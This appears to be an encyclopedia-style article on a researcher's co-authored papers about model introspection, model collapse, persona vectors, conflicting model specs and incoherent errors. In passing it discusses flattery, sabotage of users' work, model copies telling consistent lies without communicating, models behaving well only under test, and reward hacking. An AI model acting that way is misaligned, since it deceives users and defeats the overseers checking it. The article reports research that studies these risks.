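Perez is a co-author of nine of the 11 indexed papers. John Hughes, who has built software for several of the group's experiments, is on five, Mrinank Sharma on four, Fabien Roger on two and Evans on one. Perez is also on all four papers with Sharma and four of the five with Hughes, so most of Sleight's research record comes from one circle of collaborators around Perez. Most of the papers not covered below concern jailbreaks and defences against them, tests of whether models can sabotage their users' work, and ways of monitoring models.

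### What authorship meant

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether language models can introspect, gives the clearest account of Sleight's role. Its contribution statement credits him with "research management and advice, and feedback", and also credits Felix Binder with managing research. Binder wrote the proposal and built the first version of most experiments, James Chua ran most of them, and Hughes created the original code. Evans supplied the idea and supervised the project.

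Sleight is fourth of the nine authors, ahead of Hughes, so his position is a poor guide to how much technical work he did.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) has four joint first authors. A footnote marks Sleight, Hughes, Tomasz Korbak and Rajashree Agrawal, all then at Constellation, as equal contributors, which probably means equal to each other rather than to the first authors. The footnote does not list their tasks. Sleight was an Astra Fellow when he worked on model collapse, so he may have been more directly involved in this research than in the projects he later managed.

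His name appears much nearer the front of some later papers, but this seems to reflect mainly the size of the team rather than a larger role. He is second of three authors on *All Code, No Thought* (2026), second of five on Zhang and colleagues' paper about written rules, and third of five on *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). Papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program list the fellows first, then Sleight, then the more senior researchers. Zhang and colleagues' paper had one fellow, so Sleight is second. *The Hot Mess of AI* had two, so he is third. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) had six, so he is seventh of 14.

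The affiliations on the papers also give a little evidence about the uncertain order of his jobs. The model collapse paper, from April 2024, lists him at Constellation. *Looking Inward*, from October 2024, lists him at MATS, and the first fellows' papers, from July 2025, list him at Constellation again. This would fit a return to MATS after the Astra Fellowship, although researchers do not always update their affiliations.

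### Predicting one's own behaviour

People can usually report what they are thinking better than an observer can guess it. Binder and colleagues tested whether language models have a similar advantage. They define a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not report.

In one example, the researchers ask the model to imagine continuing the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and to give only the second letter of its continuation. If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct response is "u". In a separate conversation, they give the model the original phrase and check whether its prediction was right. They also ask the model to predict whether its answer to a question would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money.

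At first, models did this about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of task that neither had seen in training.

| Model | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
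|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage of self-prediction.

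The trained models could also estimate, to some extent, how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On questions like this, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while a model trained on another model's behaviour had an average error of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so Llama could not have copied the probabilities from them.

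In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If it had simply memorized facts about itself during the earlier training, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

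The ability was narrow. Models could not predict the mood of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own answer. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama (76.5% to 74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" The training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

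Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out "Fuji" and then picks out the second letter. They did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why the model fails on long answers, which it can't produce in a single internal step. It would also make the result less like human introspection than the name implies, because the model would be repeating a task and reading off the result, whereas a person reports a state they are already in.

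The researchers hoped that better introspection might one day let people ask a model about its goals, or whether it is suffering, and get an answer that doesn't just repeat its training data. The experiments are far from achieving this. Researchers can run a model to check its prediction about the second letter of its response, but they have no similar way to check a report of suffering. The same ability could also be dangerous, since copies of a model that can predict each other could tell consistent lies without communicating.

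### Training on synthetic data

Most earlier studies of model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from other models' output, discarded the old data at every step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it more realistic to assume that synthetic data accumulates online alongside existing data, and they compared the two cases.

They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus every synthetic collection so far. When only the new stories were used, each generation got worse, and by the eighth round a model was producing phrases such as "how much she lovedk". The error stayed level or fell when the earlier stories were kept.

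Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained models on synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate but did not include the original stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old data mattered in itself.

The paper also has a mathematical result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round, the fitted model generates new data with fresh noise, and the next model learns from it. Let *d* be the number of input variables, *T* the number of data points added per round and σ² the amount of noise. The expected error after the first round, when all the data are real, is

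c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each round's data replace the last, earlier work had shown that the error after *n* rounds is *c* × *n*. Every round adds the same amount of error again. If the data accumulate, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The terms shrink because the newest data make up only 1/*n* of the total by round *n*, and their noise adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of that share. After ten rounds, the error is 10*c* with replacement and about 1.55*c* with accumulation. The tenth round adds *c* to the error under replacement and *c*/100 under accumulation. The error under accumulation never exceeds π²/6 times *c*, or about 1.64*c*, however many rounds follow.

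Using more synthetic data each round without keeping the old data falls in between. The terms then shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and add up to about 2.9*c* after ten rounds. The sum grows slowly but without limit.

The researchers count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, so a model can avoid collapse and still get worse. In the regression, the error can end up 64% higher than it started. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error kept rising even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when data was replaced, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The researchers also mention another group's experiment in which a different image model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

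The language models were tiny even for 2024, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories used as "real" data. The result also depends on how fast synthetic data accumulates. In these experiments, each round added as much synthetic data as there was original data, but on the internet the proportion could grow much faster. The paper is good evidence that collapse is not inevitable, but it can't show how much damage synthetic data will do to large models.

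### Character traits and the rules for them

Sleight lists the 2025 work on persona vectors among the research he has contributed to. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers, called a direction, that tracks a character trait such as flattery. A developer can measure how far a model's state has moved in that direction to monitor the trait, or push the state the other way to weaken it. How well this works depends on how closely the direction matches the trait. A direction that goes along with flattery in one set of conversations might miss other forms of it, or adjusting it might change something else.

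Zhang and colleagues studied the character of AI models through their behavior. AI companies write documents, often called model specs or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. The researchers looked for places where the principles in these documents conflict or leave too much open. They took pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully satisfy both. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by half.

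Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, the answers differed substantially across most of the models. Ethical responsibility tended to come first for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. In 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, all five violated it. That rose to 5.1% in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues thought such joint failures pointed to a fault in the spec, because if five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Some of the cases they read did involve contradictory principles. But five models from one company could also fail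 together because they had similar training.

The failure rates depend heavily on the judges, which were also language models. Any two of the three judges agreed about 70% of the time. For the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement among judges is useful because it shows which passages of the spec are ambiguous.

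### Whether failures are consistent

Two fellows, Aryo Pradipta Gema and Alexander Hägele, led both the inverse scaling paper and *The Hot Mess of AI*. In the earlier paper, Gema and colleagues gave models very easy questions with distracting material. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out such failures, and they found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests.

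The later paper is about the kinds of mistakes models make. Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume that a very capable system with the wrong goal would pursue it consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this in a blog post, suggesting that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", whose actions do not serve any single goal. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The survey shows how people see intelligence and coherence, but it is weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

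Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein as the last author, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error incoherence". It is 0 if the model picks the same wrong answer every time, because the error is then all bias, and higher, up to 1, if its answers scatter.

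This share is separate from how often a model is wrong. For example, a model with a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, would have an incoherence of 0.25. A model with a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, would be far more accurate but have an incoherence of 0.8.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models spend longer on hard questions, where inconsistent mistakes are to be expected. But the paper's strongest finding is that the pattern remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, and their errors were more scattered.

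The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is a neat test, but the task has one correct goal built in, so it reveals little about how a model might acquire a wrong one.

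When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. An AI system that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this for tasks with a known right answer, which the method needs to measure bias. The experiments do not cover hidden goals, and a model that behaved well only in tests would show no bias there. The size of the bias also matters, not only its share of the error. A model could make very few mistakes, most of them random, and still have a small consistent tendency that does great harm.

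Critics similarly argued that the researchers' February 2026 blog summary overstated what the results meant for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues revised it to clarify that they had measured the make-up of errors, not their frequency. The researchers also warn in the summary that a model may still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal if its developers trained it to do so. They therefore want more work on how developers specify goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.
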